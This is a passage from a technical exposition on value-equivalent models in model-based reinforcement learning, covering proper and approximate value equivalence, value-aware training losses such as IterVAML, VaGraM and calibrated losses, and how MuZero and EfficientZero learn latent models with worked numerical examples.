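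It is enough for the model to be right about all *deterministic* policies, which take the same action every time they visit a given state. An environment with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy of this kind, and so does the model.

Requiring a model to match values only for deterministic policies is a weaker condition that can admit more models, as an example with a single state shows. Action L gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while action R gives no reward and leaves the agent where it is. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that R also ends the episode. It still assigns the correct values of 1 to "always L" and 0 to "always R", so planning over these policies finds the optimal one. But the model undervalues a policy that chooses L or R with equal probability on each visit. With γ = 0.9, that policy is worth 0.91 in the environment, where the agent can act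 again after each R, but only 0.5 in the model. Grimm and colleagues prove the same point with a three-state example.

Dropping even one deterministic policy from Π can break the guarantee. If "always L" is dropped in the example, a model can predict a reward of −1 for L and still be right about "always R", the only policy left. A planner using that model would then choose "always R". The same can happen in any environment where the dropped policy is the only optimal one, because the model can then undervalue it. Grimm and colleagues conclude that, without further knowledge of the environment or the agent, no smaller set of policies can guarantee optimal planning.

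That condition is demanding. The version of four rooms in the 2021 paper has 104 states and four actions, which makes about 4 × 10⁶² deterministic policies, and training can only sample from them. The paper also links MuZero's loss to proper value equivalence, but only for the policy the agent is following, and the guarantee doesn't cover equivalence for a single policy.

### A world with impossible moves

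The team trained 120 randomly initialized models of the four rooms environment for each of several orders from 1 to 60, and another 120 for proper value equivalence. They reduced each trained model to a point on a two-dimensional plot. As the order increased, the points spread further apart and the region of models that planned well grew. This matches the theory, which predicts that higher orders allow a wider range of models without making planning worse.

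They then picked one of the properly equivalent models at random and simulated the environment's optimal policy in it 5,000 times. Many of the simulated paths crossed the rooms diagonally, although the real agent can move only up, down, left and right. A diagonal step toward the goal saves time, so the model's values can be correct only if its other errors offset that gain.

This model would predict the wrong position for the agent after five steps, though its expected reward would be right. The agreement on values is also approximate. Training gradually reduced the errors on a sample of 100,000 policies, so the values match closely for policies like those in the sample but are not proven to match for all policies.

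A further experiment tested whether the larger class of models is useful in practice. The team limited the model's rank to between 20 and 104 and trained it to be right about either deterministic policies or partly random ones. At lower ranks, the models trained on deterministic policies led to better plans than those trained on partly random policies. A low-rank model can represent few sets of transition probabilities, so it is more likely to include a good one when more of them count as good.

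### When equivalence is only approximate

Trained models rarely satisfy any of these equations exactly, and the exact theory gives no guarantee for a model that comes close. *Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) therefore allows a tolerance ε. A model qualifies if its k-step Bellman updates differ from the environment's by at most ε in every state, for every policy in Π and every function in V.

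Suppose first that V contains the true value functions of all policies. An error of ε in the k-step update can recur every k steps, so the error in a policy's value is at most ε/(1 − γᵏ). As with the simulation lemma, the planner can lose up to twice that much. With γ = 0.9, k = 1 and ε = 0.1, the loss is at most 2. With k = 10 and the same ε, the bound falls to 0.31. Part of this improvement comes from a stricter requirement, because keeping the error within 0.1 is harder over ten steps than over one. A model with one-step errors of 0.1 can be off by 0.65 after ten steps, which again gives a bound of 2.

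Looking further ahead helps more when the agent has only estimates of the value functions. If these estimates are off by at most ε_v, the loss is at most

2 (ε + 2 γᵏ ε_v) / (1 − γᵏ).

With ε_v = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, errors in the value estimates add 3.6 to the bound at k = 1 but 0.21 at k = 10, because the model's predicted rewards make up more of the ten-step total and the estimated value at the end makes up less.

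The paper's most general theorem covers any set of functions V. Its bound depends on ε and on how far the environment's value functions can be from the nearest suitable combination of functions in V. Adding functions to V tends to reduce this distance, but it also gives a small model more conditions to meet, which tends to raise ε. This suggests that a small model may do better with fewer functions.

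Grimm and colleagues tested this in the Four Rooms environment. They trained models of rank 1 to 101 on 1 to 19 functions, with values drawn at random between −10 and 10, and averaged the results over ten runs. In part of the low-rank range, models trained on few functions planned better than models trained on more. The experiment shows that the conflict exists, but it doesn't provide a rule for finding the right number of functions in a new environment, where the agent can't compare the resulting policies with the best possible one.

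### Choosing what to model

So far the policies, the functions and the tolerance have been fixed in advance, and the only question has been which models qualify. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) considers an agent that must decide, as it learns, how much of the environment is worth knowing. In the motivating example, an agent plays N games at once. Each action applies to every game, the rewards are summed, and game n gives a reward of at most 1/n. The thousandth game can add at most 0.001 to the reward per step, so learning its rules is hardly worth the effort.

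An agent using *posterior sampling*, a standard method, makes the effort anyway. It keeps a probability for every possible environment, given what it has seen. Before each episode, it draws one environment at random according to these probabilities and computes the best policy for it. It then follows that policy and updates the probabilities. The agent keeps exploring until it has identified all N games, because the procedure does not distinguish important from unimportant uncertainty.

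Arumugam and Van Roy add a step based on *rate-distortion theory*, the branch of information theory that studies how few bits lossy compression needs to keep error below a given level. Their method, *value-equivalent sampling*, compresses the environment. The error, or *distortion*, is the largest squared difference between Bellman updates in the real and simplified environments, over all states and over the chosen policies and functions. Before each episode, the agent finds the compression that retains the least information while keeping the expected distortion at or below D. It then draws an environment as before, replaces it with a simplified version and plans in that.

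With D = 0, the simplified environment must be exactly value equivalent. With a larger D, the agent can ignore the games with small rewards without being told which ones they are.

The main theorem bounds the agent's expected *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with an optimal policy. Over K episodes of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most

√( Γ K R(D) ) + 2 K H √D.

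R(D) is the amount of information in the simplified environment, and Γ limits how much reward the agent gives up for each unit of information it gains. The first term covers the reward lost while learning, and its average per episode shrinks toward zero. The second term covers the reward lost to simplification, which may recur in every episode. For H = 10 and D = 0.0001, this second term is 0.2 per episode, out of a possible 10. A designer who knows how much information an agent can store, but not what loss to accept, can fix R and solve for the smallest D that the agent can reach.

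Arumugam and Van Roy's theorem assumes, without proof, that a single finite Γ holds for all episodes. Computing the best compression also requires a full probability distribution over environments, and they describe using the method in large environments as an open problem. Their result is best read as describing what an ideal agent with limited memory would try to learn.

They also tried a measure of distortion based only on the *optimal action values*, the expected return from taking each action and behaving optimally afterwards. For small environments and D = 0, the original measure gives a regret bound proportional to the number of states, while the new one gives a bound proportional to the square root of that number, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for episode length. A model with the right optimal action values also plans optimally, even if it is wrong about many inferior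 policies. The 2021 result that all deterministic policies are needed still holds, because it concerns requirements that name a set of policies in advance. A requirement on optimal values refers instead to the solution of the problem, which the agent can only estimate as it learns.

All of these definitions compare expected returns. In the opening example, the model replaced a certain 5 with an even chance of 0 or 10, and an agent that maximizes its average reward loses nothing by the exchange. An agent that wants to avoid bad outcomes would care about the difference, so its model has to preserve more than the mean of the return distribution. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses this case, starting from proper value equivalence.

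## Training losses that count only errors in value

A model either satisfies the definition of value equivalence or does not, so training also needs a loss that measures how far the model is from satisfying it. *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski, 2017) proposed such a loss before value equivalence was defined. Its method, *value-aware model learning*, measures errors in the expected value of the next state.

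### The worst case over value functions

If a model has the rewards right, its Bellman update for an action can differ from the environment's only in the expected value of the next state. For a function v, this difference is

Δ_v(s, a) = E_p[ v(s′) ] − E_p̂[ v(s′) ],

with s′ drawn from the environment's probabilities p in the first term and from the model's probabilities p̂ in the second. A natural loss is the average of Δ_v² over the stored states and actions. But the agent doesn't know the right v, since it is building the model in order to find it. Farahmand and colleagues therefore chose a set V of functions that the planner might use, and penalized the largest difference that any of them produces:

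average over (s, a) of max { Δ_v(s, a)² : v in V }.

The agent doesn't know E_p[v(s′)] either, so training replaces it with v(s′ᵢ), the value of the recorded next state. This loss needs only recorded states, actions and next states, without rewards or a value estimate. However, a designer has to choose V, and the agent has to learn the reward function separately.

Suppose again that an action always leads to state B, while the model predicts A or C with equal probability. The states A, B and C lie at positions 0, 5 and 10 on a line. If the value of each state equals its position, the expected value is 5 in both the environment and the model, so the difference is zero. Now suppose V also contains the function |x − 5|, the distance from B. Its expected value is 0 in the environment and 5 in the model, so the worst-case loss is 5² = 25, even if the agent's actual values are the positions.

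One broad choice for V is the set of all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018) showed in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that minimizing the worst-case loss is then equivalent to minimizing the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance the model's probability must be moved to match the environment's. In the example, this distance is 5. It is only 0.1 for a model that predicts position 5.1 with certainty, although that model assigns no probability to what actually happens. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a smaller set V, the Wasserstein distance is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Reducing it still limits the value error, but may require more accuracy than the planner needs.

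The maximum difference over value functions is easy to compute when the functions are weighted sums of fixed features. If the weight vector has Euclidean norm at most 1, the maximum is the Euclidean distance between the expected feature vectors in the environment and in the model. There is no such formula when the value functions are neural networks, and the function with the largest difference is hard to find.

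The 2017 paper bounds the fitted model's loss in terms of the best available model's error, the complexity of the model class and the number n of transitions. The part of the bound due to limited data shrinks as 1/√n. Good likelihood also limits the loss, because |Δ_v| is at most √(2 KL) times the largest value of |v|, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. However, this bound can be very loose. If V contains only constant functions, every model has zero loss, however poor its likelihood.

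### Using the current value estimate

Farahmand, in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018), removed the search for a worst case. Value iteration, the repeated Bellman update that finds the best policy, uses only one function at a time. In round k the agent has an estimate v_k, and the model needs to be right only about the expected value of v_k at the next state. The agent therefore fits a model that minimizes

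(1/n) Σᵢ ( v_k(s′ᵢ) − E_p̂[ v_k(s′) ] )²,

where p̂ predicts from the recorded state sᵢ and action aᵢ. It uses this model to compute v_(k+1), then fits the model again with the new values. The loss needs the same transitions as before plus the current value estimate, which in turn depends on rewards.

In the column of squares from the first section, suppose the current value estimate is 1 for square 3 and 0 for squares 1 and 2. The model must predict how often a move from square 2 reaches square 3. For a move down from square 1, it may predict that the agent reaches square 2 or stays put, because both squares have the same estimated value. After the next update, the estimate for square 2 is 0.72, so the model must distinguish these outcomes.

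Farahmand proved one bound for a single round and another for the final policy. In a single round, the fitted model's mean squared value error exceeds that of the best model in its class by at most a term that shrinks as n^(−1/(1+α)), where n is the number of samples and α lies between 0 and 1. More complex classes have a larger α, so the rate ranges from 1/n for the simplest classes to 1/√n for the most complex. With unlimited data, the fitted model has as low a value error as the best model in its class. Likelihood training lacks this guarantee, as the three-state example in the previous section showed.

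After K rounds, the resulting policy falls short of the best possible one, on average, by at most

2γ/(1 − γ)² × [ C ( ε_fit + γ ε_model ) + 2 γᴷ R ].

Here ε_fit is the largest error in fitting the value function in any round, ε_model is the model's largest value error, and R bounds the size of the rewards. The factor C compares the data with the states and actions that policies could reach. It is large if a policy could spend much time in situations that are rare in the data, and infinite if a policy could reach a situation with no data. As with likelihood training, the delivery robot gets no guarantee about its south corridor.

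Even with full coverage, the factor in front is 180 at γ = 0.9, so the bound is more useful for identifying the sources of error than for predicting their size. The proof also assumes independent samples and a convex class of models, so that any weighted average of two models in the class is also in it. Classes of neural networks generally aren't convex.

### Why early versions failed

Farahmand's 2018 paper contained no experiments. In *Decision-Aware Model Learning for Actor-Critic Methods* (2020), Lovatto, Bueno and colleagues tried value-aware training with algorithms that learn a policy and a value function together. They found the combination difficult, and likelihood training often performed better with less computation. Later papers cite this work as evidence that the iterative loss is unstable.

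Part of the difficulty is circular. Early value estimates are wrong, the model learns to reproduce them, and the agent then uses the model to compute its next estimates. The gradient of the loss can also vanish. For a deterministic model that predicts the single next state f, the gradient with respect to f is

−2 ( v(s′) − v(f) ) ∇v(f),

where ∇v(f) is the slope of the value function at f. If rewards are rare and the estimate is still zero everywhere, every prediction is perfect by this measure and the model learns nothing. Even when the observed next state has a high value, a prediction that lands where the value function is flat produces a large error but no direction in which to correct it.

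A third failure comes from matching a value at the wrong state. In the column of squares, suppose the model predicts that a move down from square 1 reaches square 3 with probability 0.72 and otherwise leaves the agent in place. If the values of the three squares are 0, 0.72 and 1, the expected value after the move is 0.72, which is correct. After one more update, the values of squares 1 and 2 are 0.65 and 0.85. The same model now gives an expected value of 0.90, but the correct value is 0.85.

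With neural networks, the state with the matching value may not exist. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Voelcker and colleagues, tested this on a pendulum swing-up task. A small network trained with the iterative loss fitted the first value function well, then diverged rapidly once the value function changed. It had learned to predict states that the pendulum can't reach, where the value network hadn't been trained but its output happened to match. A linear model, which is less flexible, remained stable and had a lower value error with this loss than with squared prediction error.

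### Weighting errors by the slope of the value function

The same paper proposed a remedy, VaGraM, which evaluates the value function only at states that actually occurred. Close to an observed next state s′, a straight-line approximation gives

v(f) − v(s′) ≈ Σⱼ gⱼ ( fⱼ − s′ⱼ ),

where fⱼ is the prediction for coordinate j and gⱼ is the slope of v in that coordinate at s′. Minimizing the square of this sum would still admit absurd predictions, because errors in different coordinates can cancel. With slopes of 3 and 1, errors of 100 and −300 add up to zero. VaGraM therefore squares each term before adding:

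Σⱼ gⱼ² ( fⱼ − s′ⱼ )².

This is ordinary squared error with a separate weight for each coordinate of each transition. VaGraM derives these weights from the agent's own value estimate, whereas the weighting schemes in the second section needed an expert trajectory or a list of relevant variables. The weights are only as good as that estimate, and they are zero where the value function is flat, so the vanishing-gradient problem remains. To limit the damage from poor early estimates, the team started training the value function on real transitions alone and raised the share of imagined transitions to 95 percent over the first 40,000 steps.

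On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, VaGraM and likelihood training performed equally well with networks of the usual size. With two layers of 64 neurons, the likelihood-trained models couldn't keep the robot upright, while VaGraM retained almost all of its performance. A deterministic model trained on plain squared error also beat the likelihood-trained one, though not VaGraM, so part of the gap came from VaGraM's use of a deterministic model.

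VaGraM also earned much more reward than likelihood training when the team added 15 irrelevant numbers to the observations. With 20, neither method could reliably keep the robot upright, because the value function no longer distinguished relevant from irrelevant numbers well enough. A software error had affected the paper's first results on other robots. In the corrected runs, VaGraM matched likelihood training on two of them but was unstable on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the slopes of the value function varied sharply. Normalizing the value network stabilized VaGraM on Ant but worsened performance on the other two.

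### Latent models made the iterative loss usable

These early experiments used models that predict the observed variables directly. Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023), in *λ-models*, instead used a latent model and compared the value of the predicted latent state with the value of the latent state that the encoder produced from the next observation. They also added an auxiliary loss, the squared distance between those two latent states. This loss gives the model something to learn before the value estimates are meaningful, and it discourages predictions far from the encodings of real states.

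On three simulated robot tasks, the latent model improved performance, and the iterative loss did about as well as MuZero's. MuZero's loss has a slightly different target, the real reward plus the discounted value of the next state. But both value-aware losses decisively outperformed the auxiliary loss alone only on the hardest task, humanoid running. With smaller networks, MuZero's loss kept a steady advantage on the two easier tasks, while the iterative loss gave erratic results. On the humanoid task, no small model did better than random behavior.

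The auxiliary loss is therefore partly responsible for the improvement. Without it, the iterative loss diverged on the higher-dimensional tasks in 2023. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) found the iterative loss stable without the auxiliary loss, but they still needed the auxiliary loss for more than trivial performance on the humanoid tasks. The instability that Lovatto and colleagues encountered thus seems to have resulted largely from how researchers built the models, but the solution depends on a second loss that isn't based on values.

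### Why sampled losses favor too little randomness

The 2025 paper places the iterative and MuZero losses in a single family with two settings. The model predicts m steps ahead, and the target uses b further steps of real rewards before it falls back on a value estimate:

( v(ŝ_m) − [ r_m + γ r_(m+1) + … + γ^(b−1) r_(m+b−1) + γᵇ v(s_(m+b)) ] )².

Here ŝ_m is the predicted state. Setting b = 0 removes rewards from the target, and also setting m = 1 gives the iterative loss. MuZero's loss has m ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1. With m = 0, the loss does not use the model and reduces to ordinary model-free value learning.

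Most systems in this family use deterministic models. A stochastic model predicts a distribution, and the simplest way to train it is to draw one next state ŝ and compare its value with that of the observed s′. The two draws are independent, so when one expands the square and takes the average, the cross terms vanish. The average loss is

( E[v(ŝ)] − E[v(s′)] )² + Var[v(ŝ)] + Var[v(s′)].

The first term is the intended loss. The last term depends only on the environment, so training can't change it. The middle term is the variance of the model's predicted values, and training can reduce it by making the model less random than the environment.

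The slippery square shows the effect. As in the first update, a successful move down leads to a value of 1 and a failed one to a value of 0. Suppose the model gives success a probability of q, when the true probability is 0.8. The sampled loss is 1 when the model's draw and the real outcome disagree and 0 when they agree, so its average is

0.2 q + 0.8 (1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.6 q.

The average loss is 0.32 for the correct model, q = 0.8, but 0.20 for q = 1. Training therefore converges to a model in which the square isn't slippery, and the Bellman update is 0.90 instead of 0.72. More data would not help, since the calculation already uses exact averages.

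A loss is *calibrated* if minimizing it always selects a model that meets the intended loss when the class contains one. The sampled loss is not calibrated. Averaging the values of k draws before comparing the average with v(s′) divides the variance term by k. In the example, two draws still give q = 1 and four draws give q = 0.9, so the error shrinks but doesn't disappear.

The correction in the 2025 paper subtracts the extra term. If v̄ is the average value of the k predicted states and σ̂² is an estimate of their variance from the same draws, the corrected loss is

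( v̄ − v(s′) )² − σ̂²/k.

The corrected loss equals, on average, the intended loss plus the environment's own variance, and in the example its minimum is at q = 0.8. The correction needs at least two samples from the model, which are easy to get because the agent can sample its model any number of times, whereas it usually observes only one outcome of each action in the environment.

When MuZero's loss also trains the value function, it can teach wrong values even if the model is perfect. A perfect model of the slippery square may draw "success" when the real move failed, and training then pushes the value of success toward the value of failure. Both outcomes have the same average target of 0.8, so an agent trained only on this move would learn a value of 0.8 for each. The correction can make the average value right, but not the separate values that a planner needs to choose between states.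 Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend the corrected loss for the model and ordinary value learning for the value function.

A deterministic model avoids the variance term and can be enough even in a random environment. If values vary continuously over a connected latent space, some latent state has a value of exactly 0.8, and the model can predict that state. The paper proves this for a single step under further continuity conditions. It doesn't show that training will find such a model, and the auxiliary loss may interfere because it favors the average of the possible next latent states. The value of that average state equals the average value only if the value function is linear in the latent state.

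### How much the correction helps

Voelcker and colleagues first tested the correction on 1,000 randomly generated 50-state problems, limiting the rank of the models so that they couldn't represent the environment fully. When transitions were almost deterministic, the correction made no difference to the iterative loss. As transitions became more random, the corrected version gave the most accurate values, ahead of both the uncorrected version and likelihood training. The MuZero-style loss did poorly even in deterministic problems, because the models started out highly random. These tests used a fixed policy and the true rewards, so they measured the accuracy of values, not the quality of decisions.

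The second set of experiments used latent models on three tasks with a simulated humanoid and four with a simulated dog. On the humanoid tasks, the correction clearly improved performance with the MuZero-style loss and slightly improved it with the iterative loss. The correction mattered less on the dog tasks with either loss.

The evidence for stochastic models was also mixed. They outperformed deterministic models on the dog tasks even though the simulator is deterministic, possibly because their randomness makes it harder for the agent to exploit model errors. On the humanoid tasks, a deterministic model with the uncorrected iterative loss did best overall. The calibration result therefore gives designers who already use a deterministic model little reason to change. It matters more to those who want a stochastic model, such as one built on a pretrained language model.

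### Losses based on the policy and its return

Other methods target the policy more directly. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes policy-aware model learning as training the model to give an accurate *policy gradient*, the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters to increase reward. This can be easier than getting values right, because a model that overestimates the return of every policy by the same amount still gives the correct policy gradient. A related method from D'Oro and colleagues keeps the likelihood loss and gives more weight to transitions with a larger effect on the policy gradient.

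Optimal Model Design, the method of Nikishin and colleagues from the second section, saves computation by not backpropagating through every step of the planner. Instead, it differentiates the Bellman equation that the planner's final values satisfy, which shows how a small change in the model would shift those values. According to *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), neither this method nor those based on policy gradients had yet produced strong results beyond toy problems.

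In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach and colleagues train the model and the policy to maximize the same quantity, a lower bound on the logarithm of expected return. Let p(τ) be the probability of a trajectory τ in the environment, q(τ) its probability in the model under the same policy, and R(τ) its return, which must be positive. Then

log E_p[ R(τ) ] ≥ E_q[ log R(τ) + log p(τ) − log q(τ) ].

The first term on the right rewards high returns inside the model, and the other two penalize trajectories that are more likely in the model than in the environment. The agent can't compute p(τ), so it trains a classifier to tell real transitions from imagined ones and uses the output to estimate the difference.

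The best model under this bound is optimistic, like the control-as-inference model in the second section. Suppose a move succeeds with probability 0.8, and the return is 1 if it succeeds and 0.5 if it fails. The bound is exact when the model's probability of success is 0.89. The expected return is 0.9 in the environment but 0.94 in this model, so a planner that used the model's predictions without correcting them would overestimate the move's return.

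## How MuZero learns a model without predicting observations

MuZero combines a latent model and a value-aware loss with tree search. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, had reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, but it relied on a simulator to compute the position after each move, list the legal moves and detect the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three functions with a single learned model. This let the same algorithm learn Atari games from the screen without being given any rules.

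### Choosing a move

MuZero consists of three neural networks, h, g and f:

z₀ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

(r̂_k, z_k) = g(z_(k−1), a_k)

(π̂_k, v̂_k) = f(z_k).

The encoder h turns the observations up to time t into a latent state z₀. The dynamics network g takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The prediction network f estimates the value of a latent state and gives a probability for each action in that state.

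In Atari, h receives the last 32 frames and the 32 actions that led to them, since an action doesn't always have a visible effect. Those frames contain about 885,000 numbers, while the latent state has 9,216. In chess, h receives the last 100 positions, because the program could not predict draws correctly from a shorter history.

For each move, the agent runs the Monte Carlo tree search described in the first section, with latent states as the nodes. The dynamics network extends the tree, and the prediction network estimates the value of each new node and steers the search toward promising actions. After 50 rounds in Atari, or 800 in a board game, the search returns an estimate of the current state's value and the number of times it tried each action. The agent is most likely to take the action the search tried most often.

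### Training along the recorded actions

The agent stores its observations, actions, rewards and the results of each search. To train the networks, the program picks a time t from a stored game, encodes the observations up to that point and applies g five times, using the actions the agent actually took. It then compares the predictions at each step with three targets.

The reward target is the reward that the agent received. The policy target is the share of tries that the search gave to each action. If the search tried three actions 30, 15 and 5 times, the target probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The value target combines n real rewards with the value ν that a later search found:

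G_t = r_(t+1) + γ r_(t+2) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ r_(t+n) + γⁿ ν_(t+n).

With γ = 0.9, rewards of 0, 0 and 1 over three steps, and a search value of 2 at the end, the value target is 0.81 + 0.729 × 2 ≈ 2.27. MuZero used n = 10 steps in Atari. In board games, the value target was the final result, −1, 0 or 1.

The loss adds up the errors over K = 5 steps:

Σₖ [ ℓʳ(r_(t+k), r̂_k) + ℓᵛ(G_(t+k), v̂_k) + ℓᵖ(π_(t+k), π̂_k) ] + c‖θ‖².

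Here π_(t+k) is the policy target, and the last term is a small penalty on large parameters θ. For board games, ℓᵛ is the squared error. Squared error was less stable for Atari because scores vary widely in scale. For Atari, MuZero therefore applies a transformation that shrinks large target values, and the networks predict a probability for each whole number from −300 to 300. A transformed target of 3.7 becomes a weight of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4.

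This loss trains all three networks together. An error in the value predicted five steps ahead leads to corrections in f, in all five applications of g and in h, so the encoder can learn to keep information that becomes useful only several moves later. The policy target is usually better than the network's prediction because the search has looked ahead. As the network learns to match this target, the next search starts from a better guess. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes planning and representation learning in MuZero as tightly integrated for this reason.

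The search targets seem to matter a lot. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's loss with that of Q-learning, a standard model-free method, and kept the network size and amount of training the same. The Q-learning agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They suggest that search provides a stronger learning signal than Q-learning's noisy and biased targets.

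MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its median score on 57 Atari games was 2,041 percent, on a scale where 0 percent is the score from random play and 100 percent is a human tester's score. These results were records at the time but are now mostly of historical interest.

### What the latent state may leave out

The loss has no term for the next image or the true state of the game, and none that compares z₁ with the encoding of the next observation. After one real step, the same moment has two latent states, one that g predicted and one that h computed from the new observation. They have similar training targets for value and policy, but nothing else in the loss makes them alike.

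The model learns some rules only indirectly. MuZero excludes illegal moves at the root of the search tree, where the game's rules are available, but not deeper down. There it relies on the network having learned to assign low probability to moves that never occur in the training data. The search can also continue past checkmate. Training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the model should keep predicting the same value.

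Earlier networks had also learned models by predicting values. Schrittwieser and colleagues trace the idea to the Predictron (2017), whose internal steps didn't have to correspond to real states as long as the predicted rewards added up to the right value. It had no actions, so it could evaluate a situation but not choose a move. Value Iteration Networks (2016) build repeated Bellman updates into a network's layers, and TreeQN (2018) does the same with a tree search. Both learn an abstract model as part of estimating optimal values. The closest predecessor is the Value Prediction Network (2017), which follows real actions through a latent model, predicts rewards and values, and plans with a simple lookahead search. MuZero added a learned policy and a more powerful search.

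### Searching old games again

Stored search results become outdated as the networks improve. *MuZero Reanalyze*, a variant in the same paper, reruns the search on old trajectories with the latest parameters. The recorded observations, actions and rewards stay the same, but the policy targets improve. The variant used fresh policy targets in 80 percent of its updates and took the value at the end of each n-step target from a recent copy of the network.

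This let the agent learn more from each game. Reanalyze drew each stored state twice on average, compared with 0.1 times in the original version. To avoid overfitting the value function, the team reduced the weight of the value loss to a quarter and shortened the value target from ten real rewards to five. With 200 million frames per game, a hundredth of what the original version used, the median Atari score was 731 percent, compared with 431 percent for the best earlier agent with that much data.

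Reanalysis improves the search results for states the agent has visited. It can't supply the outcome of an action the agent never tried, because that outcome can only come from the environment.

### A bound for the behavior policy

In a 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues proved a connection between a low MuZero loss and value equivalence for a simplified version of the loss. They used squared errors for rewards and values, left out the policy term, and treated the values found by search as equal to the network's own estimates v.

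A model gives a policy π its true value function v_π exactly when K Bellman updates in the model leave v_π unchanged. The proof therefore bounds the size of v_π − T̃_πᴷ v_π, where T̃_π is the model's Bellman operator and π is the behavior policy. It has four steps:

1. An average of squared errors is never smaller than the square of the average error. A small loss therefore means that the predicted rewards and values are close to the right averages at every step from 0 to K.
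2. At step 0, before the model has predicted anything, the loss compares v with its own n-step Bellman update in the environment. If the two differ by δ, then v differs from v_π by at most δ/(1 − γⁿ).
3. The reward errors and the value error at step K together limit how far a K-step update of v in the model can be from the correct one.
4. Adding the errors from the second and third steps gives a limit on the error for v_π itself.

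The result is

‖v_π − T̃_πᴷ v_π‖² ≤ C × (average loss),

where both sides are averages over the states that π visits in the long run.

The second step controls the error of v only on average over those states, but the model may predict a state that π rarely visits. Grimm and colleagues therefore assume that the value error is smooth, meaning that the largest error in any state is less than κ times the root-mean-square error over visited states. Suppose v is wrong by 1 in a state that gets one visit in 10,000 and correct everywhere else. The root-mean-square error is 0.01, so κ must be more than 100. If π never visits the state, no finite κ is large enough. The assumption thus rules out large errors confined to states that π rarely or never visits, which are the errors that matter most when a planner considers something new.

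The constant is also large. In practical settings C = a(a + K + 2), with a = γᴷ(κ + γⁿ)/(1 − γⁿ). MuZero's Atari settings were K = 5, n = 10 and γ = 0.997. Even at κ = 1, the smallest possible value, C is about 4,800, so an average loss of 0.01 allows an error of nearly 7. The theorem therefore explains what the loss is meant to achieve, but it can't be used to certify a trained model.

Most importantly, the theorem covers only the behavior policy, while the third section's guarantee of optimal planning requires the model to be right about every deterministic policy. For example, the delivery robot's model could satisfy the single-policy condition but be wrong about the south corridor, which a tree search would also consider.

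### Adding past policies to the loss

Grimm and colleagues applied the theory by training the model on policies the agent had followed before, since training can't include all deterministic policies. They periodically saved the parts of the network that predict policy and value, kept 128 copies, and added a loss that required the model to predict the values of these past policies too. Because the rewards came from the current policy, they used V-trace, a standard correction that reweights rewards according to how likely the saved policy was to take the same actions.

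They tested this on 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames per game and three runs of each version. The median human-normalized score improved. Average scores rose in 32 games, fell in 21 and stayed the same in four. The score rose from about 152,000 to 572,000 in Road Runner but fell from about 23,500 to 13,700 in James Bond. A statistical test across games favored the new version (p = 0.044).

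This is modest evidence for the theory. Predicting more value functions might also help by giving the network more to learn from, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Past policies of one agent probably resemble each other, so the model still learns little about behavior the agent never tried. Grimm and colleagues note that training on stored old trajectories may bring some of the same benefits.

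### Why EfficientZero added a consistency loss

MuZero needed a lot of data. On Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows the agent only about two hours of play in each of 26 games, MuZero's median score was 23 percent of the human level. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) argued in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that MuZero's three training targets don't provide enough information to learn a good model. The reward is a single number and often zero. The value target depends on the network's own noisy estimates, and the policy target depends on a search in the model the agent is still learning.

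Their system, EfficientZero, encodes the next observation and trains g to predict that encoding, a comparison that MuZero leaves out. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to match at each step instead of a few. EfficientZero repeats the comparison for five steps. It treats the encoding of the real observation as a fixed target, so the loss only moves the prediction toward the encoding.

EfficientZero made two other changes. First, it predicts the sum of rewards over several steps, which Ye and colleagues call the *value prefix*, instead of each separate reward. In Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say in which frame the point will be lost. Second, it corrects the value targets from old games by using fewer rewards from older games before switching to the value from a new search.

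Ye and colleagues removed each change in turn and measured the average human-normalized scores, where 1 is human level:

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| EfficientZero | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| Without consistency loss | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Without value prefix | 1.48 | 0.55 |
| Without corrected value targets | 1.47 | 0.84 |

The consistency loss made the largest difference. To find out why, the team froze trained models and fitted a decoder that turned latent states back into images. The decoder could reconstruct the current screen from the encoder's output whether or not the model had been trained with the consistency loss. But it could reconstruct the basic picture from predicted states only if the model had been trained with that loss. Ye and colleagues conclude that the predicted states drift away from the encoded ones without it. However, those predicted states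 may still have contained the information needed for planning in a form the decoder couldn't read.

The need for extra supervision depends on the amount of data and the type of observation. Ye and colleagues found that with more data, the consistency loss still sped up training considerably, but the corrected value targets were unnecessary. They also cite earlier work in which a similar loss had mixed effects in two environments with only a few state variables.

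A consistency loss doesn't replace value training either. In *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022) found that when an agent's model learned only to predict its own latent states, the agent's value estimates at those predicted states consistently deviated from the true returns. Their method also matches the values of all available actions at the predicted and real next states. For the action the agent took, the target includes real rewards, but for the others it is only the agent's current estimate. They kept the latent prediction loss to stabilize early training.

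### TD-MPC and continuous actions

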